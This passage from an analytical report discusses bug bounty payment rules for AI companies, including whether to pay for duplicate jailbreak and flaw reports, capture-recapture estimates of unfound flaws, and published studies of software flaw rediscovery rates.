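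AI tools also weaken the assumption that a researcher can look for only one flaw at a time, because someone who runs several AI agents might search for both flaws in the model with little extra time or money. The payment rule would then have less effect on where she looks and more on how many reports she sends. Maillart and colleagues' finding that newcomers bring fresh skills may also hold less well if many newcomers use the same AI model.

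AI companies could study these questions more easily than most software companies, because participants in their private programmes test models on accounts the company can monitor, including their failed attempts. A company could randomly divide participants into two groups, pay one group for only the first report of each flaw and the other for the first three, and compare the hours spent on each target and the number of different flaws found. Each group would need its own queue, so that reports from one did not count as duplicates in the other.

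## What is lost when repeat reports go unpaid

A company that pays only for the first report of a flaw saves money on the rest, and its engineers can usually start a repair with one report. But a second, independent report of the same flaw may still be useful, for example in helping the company estimate how soon an attacker might find it.

### What a second report can show

Suppose two people, working separately, report within the same week that an email assistant leaks files. An attacker could probably find the leak soon too. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that the value of a report depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own staff did. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) similarly thought in *Taking Stock* that if two flaws are equally severe, a company should first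 repair the one that other people are more likely to find.

A repeat report that arrives after a repair can show that the repair failed or, if there has been a later update, that the update brought the flaw back, which Google has warned can happen with AI models. An analyst who closes the report as a duplicate without testing the current version would miss this evidence.

A second report also helps when a prompt works so rarely that staff cannot reproduce it, because a matching report from an independent researcher makes it much less likely that the first researcher made a mistake.

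The number of repeat reports doesn't show how often a prompt works, because people who tried it and failed rarely write in. To estimate the success rate, the company needs to know how many attempts each person made. If one researcher succeeded three times in 150 tries and another succeeded once in 50, the combined rate is 4 in 200, or 2%. This rate is probably a little high, since a researcher with no successes would have had nothing to report. A company that can run the prompt a few hundred times itself will get a better estimate, probably for less money.

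### Estimating how many flaws remain

Repeat reports can also help a company estimate how many flaws nobody has reported. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one group of researchers finds 40 flaws in a product. A second group, working separately, finds 30, of which 10 are also on the first group's list. The second group has found a quarter of the first group's flaws. If it found a quarter of all the flaws in the product, then its 30 flaws are a quarter of the total:

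40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

The groups have found 60 different flaws, so about 60 remain. This estimate is rough because the groups have only ten flaws in common. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 70 to 160 flaws in total. Still, without the ten repeats, the company would know only that the product had at least 60 flaws.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are much easier than others, both groups will tend to find the easy ones, and the estimate will be too low. Here is an invented product that would give the same results on average:

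| | Flaws in the product | First group finds | Second group finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 20 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Hard flaws | 240 | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| All flaws | 260 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The company would again estimate 120 flaws, but the product has 260. Eight of the ten repeats are of easy flaws, so they give very little information about how many hard ones are left.

Missing repeat reports, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose people in the second group recognise five of their ten repeats and don't submit them because they expect no money for them. The company then receives 25 reports from that group, five of which match the first group's, and estimates 40 × 25 ÷ 5 = 200 flaws. The estimate is also too high if the groups have different skills and so rarely find the same flaws. Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders and internal staff reported different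 types of browser flaws, so comparing a company's own list with its bounty reports could exaggerate how many flaws remain.

For jailbreaks, the estimate also depends on whether the company counts prompts, techniques or something else. A company should therefore treat the estimate as a rough guide, and be especially wary if it is low.

### How often people rediscover flaws

Three studies have measured how often somebody else finds a known software flaw, and they give quite different answers.

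*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Andy Bogart at the research organisation RAND, examined 207 flaws that a private research group had collected over 14 years and kept secret. Governments wanted to know how risky it was to keep such flaws for spying instead of reporting them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that US officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to share flaws if rediscovery was rare enough and the flaws lasted long enough.

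RAND estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws each year, and that the average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years, according to the press release quoted by Flashpoint. At a constant 5.7% per year, outsiders would find about a third of the flaws in 6.9 years. But about a quarter of the exploits (working attacks built on the flaws) lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or longer, according to The Intercept (2017).

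Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 serious flaws reported in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a different person or organisation also reported it, usually before the fix became public. They found that 340 of the flaws, or 12.7%, were rediscovered.

Atefi and colleagues had far more data, with about 25,000 valid reports for Chromium and 6,000 for Firefox, at all severity levels. They compared stable releases, which most people use, with development releases, which mainly testers use.

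| Study | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | An outsider publicly disclosed a flaw that a private group already held | About 5.7% per year |
| Herr and colleagues | A second party reported a serious flaw | Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9%, OpenSSL 3.5% |
| Atefi and colleagues | A different person reported the same flaw | Chromium 8.6% (stable) and 4.3% (development); Firefox 9.3% and 12.4% |

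Estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered differ most over the first few months. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders rediscovered less than 1% of the flaws within 90 days. Herr and colleagues put the figure at 9.5% for Chrome after three months and 20.2% for Android. They thought most of the gap came from differences in the studies' questions and data, but still called it striking.

Both methods miss some rediscoveries. If a criminal found one of the flaws in RAND's collection and kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart could not count that rediscovery. Herr and colleagues counted only people who reported what they found, and some projects kept poor records. For example, two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project credited only one.

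Duplicate counts can also include repeat reports from the same source. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues counted some Chrome flaws that one person or Google's automated testing system had reported twice. Rechecking the records lowered the duplicate rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. Their revised figure for Chrome, which covers stable releases, is reasonably close to the 8.6% that Atefi and colleagues found for flaws of all severities.

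A high rate of repeat reports doesn't necessarily mean that flaws are easy to find. In Chromium, the rate was twice as high for stable releases as for development releases. But about 6.5 times as many outsiders reported flaws in the stable releases, and repairs took about 6.5 times as long, which gave people many more chances to find the same flaw. Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in stable releases were harder to find.

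Rediscoveries also clustered in the first few days after a report and then became much rarer. This suggests that a small number of flaws are easy to find and a larger number may stay hidden for a long time. Capture-recapture underestimates the total number of flaws in that situation.

All three studies cover ordinary software. Jailbreaks could be rediscovered much less often than ordinary bugs if there are thousands of different ones, or much more often if most researchers try the same few techniques.

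### Annoyed researchers and missing reports

Duplicates are common enough to matter to researchers. They made up about 15% of valid reports for Chromium and 21% for Firefox. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reported that they make up 30% to 40% of submissions to bug bounties generally.

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked researchers how much duplicate reports bothered them. They asked 56 people to list the challenges and benefits of bounty work, then had 159 rate the items, and interviewed 24. Duplicates ranked fourth or fifth among 16 challenges (the paper's text and table disagree), and slow or missing replies ranked first. Under their statistical model, a researcher would rate slow or missing replies as a bigger problem than duplicates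 about five times in eight.

Six interviewees blamed duplicates on companies that took too long to fix flaws. Four said duplicates were inevitable. Others worried that companies might be dishonest, and four said that being added to the original report, even without a reward, reassured them that the company wasn't lying.

The interviews are good evidence that unpaid duplicates annoy people, but much weaker evidence that they stop people from reporting. Two interviewees said they might not report a possible flaw, but their reason was to avoid arguments about whether it was in scope. Two others avoided flaws they thought were popular with other researchers, which changes what they look for but not whether they report what they find. One interviewee said frustration with bounty programmes made exploiting flaws more attractive, but did not tie this to duplicates in particular.

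The survey recruited active researchers, so it could easily have missed people who had given up. It also dates from around 2019 and 2020, before companies offered bounties for chatbots. The more recent complaint about Anthropic, reported by iGuRu.gr, was about unanswered emails, which is closer to the survey's top problem than to duplicate reports.

*Observations From an Online Security Competition* claimed that paying only the first reporter had caused researchers to flock to new programmes. It cited Maillart and colleagues, whose results do not show this.

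Refusing to pay for repeat reports probably stops few reports from being sent, because a researcher who finds a flaw usually doesn't know whether somebody else has already reported it. If a flaw is worth $1,000 and she thinks there is a 35% chance that her report is a duplicate, she can still expect $650 on average for sending it. She has already done the hard work of finding the flaw, so she has little reason to keep it to herself. The rule is more likely to discourage her from starting the search, or from sending reports she knows are repeats, such as one about a jailbreak that is already on social media.

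Reports to curl rose after it stopped paying for them, which suggests that many people will report without a reward, although other organisations paid for some of the research behind those reports.

A bounty platform could use its existing records to test whether researchers send fewer reports after a repeat report goes unpaid. It could compare pairs of researchers who reported the same flaw within a day of each other, counting how many reports each sent over the following year. Which of the two reported first is largely luck, so if those who narrowly missed the reward sent far fewer reports, the rule of paying only the first reporter would be a likely cause.

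### Reasons not to pay

The direct cost of paying for duplicates might be modest. Chromium received about 18 duplicates for every 100 original reports, and Firefox about 26. If bounty reports followed the same pattern, paying for every duplicate in full would raise the bill by about 18% or 26%. If 35% of reports were duplicates, as in the earlier example, the bill would rise by 54%.

These figures hold only if researchers keep behaving as they do now, which is unlikely. Herr and colleagues noted that some people already submit the same flaw under several aliases. If every report earned $5,000, somebody who reported one flaw under their own name and four aliases could collect $25,000, and the company would wrongly conclude that the flaw was easy to find.

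Public jailbreaks would make this even easier, because people could copy them. Anthropic encourages people to report these jailbreaks through a single official channel, but reserves its maximum reward for novel ones. The first report of a jailbreak from social media may be valuable, but the next hundred would mostly repeat the same post, and paying even $250 for each would cost $25,000.

Paying later reporters also weakens the incentive to hurry. Under a first-reporter rule, a researcher who waits a week to polish her report may lose the bounty. If the second report paid as much as the first, she could take her time, and attackers would have longer to use the flaw.

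AI tools complicate the argument that duplicate reports are informative. If ten people ask the same model to search the same code, they may send ten matching reports that are hardly independent. Herr and colleagues faced a similar objection about automated testing tools and argued that flaws found with them should still count, because attackers can use the same tools. That seems right for measuring danger. But shared tools also increase the overlap between reports, which makes a company using capture-recapture underestimate how many flaws remain.

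### Paying for some repeats

A company doesn't have to choose between paying for every duplicate and paying for none. Several existing programmes reward particular kinds of repeat report.

The cheapest way to pay for duplicates is to split one reward among people who report a flaw at nearly the same time, as Mozilla's programmes do for reports within a few days of the first. But many duplicates arrive later. In the Chrome data, about a third of the flaws rediscovered within a year were found again only after more than a month. Reports showing that a fix has failed would also go unpaid under a short window.

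A small confirmation fee could cover those later reports. 0DIN comes closest to this by paying reduced amounts to the second and third people who report a low-severity flaw. Suppose a company paid $250 for each of the first two independent duplicates of a flaw. At the rate Herr and colleagues found, 127 of every 1,000 flaws would have at least one duplicate, and roughly a quarter of those would have a second. The company would pay about 159 fees, or $40,000 per 1,000 flaws. If the fees attracted many more duplicates, the total could reach $500,000, so the company would do better to ask for extra information in return, such as the model version and the number of failed attempts. Google already pays for some duplicates that improve or speed up a repair.

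Despite the risk of stockpiling, a company gets the most useful information for its money when it pays people to show that a repair fails, as HackerOne's standards recommend. Some of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed considered the chance of being paid again for breaking a repair when they judged how much a programme might earn them. The company can replay old prompts automatically after every update, so it needs to pay outsiders only for variations that its own tests miss.

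Credit costs even less, but it is a poor substitute for money. Bugcrowd gives later reporters some points, and 0DIN names them but doesn't pay them once the paid places are filled. In the survey, researchers ranked reputation second to last among ten benefits of bounty work, ahead of only merchandise and other non-cash rewards. By the survey's model, they would rate money above reputation about four times in five. Letting a researcher see the original report would probably do more good than points, because she could check the decision and learn how somebody else found the flaw, and researchers ranked learning second only to money. For jailbreaks, though, secrecy rules may prevent the company from sharing the report.

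Research grants, such as those Google planned for jailbreaks, pay for researchers' time, so it doesn't matter who reports a flaw first. A company could use the same money to make a proper capture-recapture estimate. It would pay two separate groups to test the same version of a model, forbid them to share findings, and ask them to report every flaw, including those they suspected were already known. Because nobody would lose money by reporting a repeat, the company could trust the overlap between the groups' reports more than the duplicates sent to its ordinary bounty.
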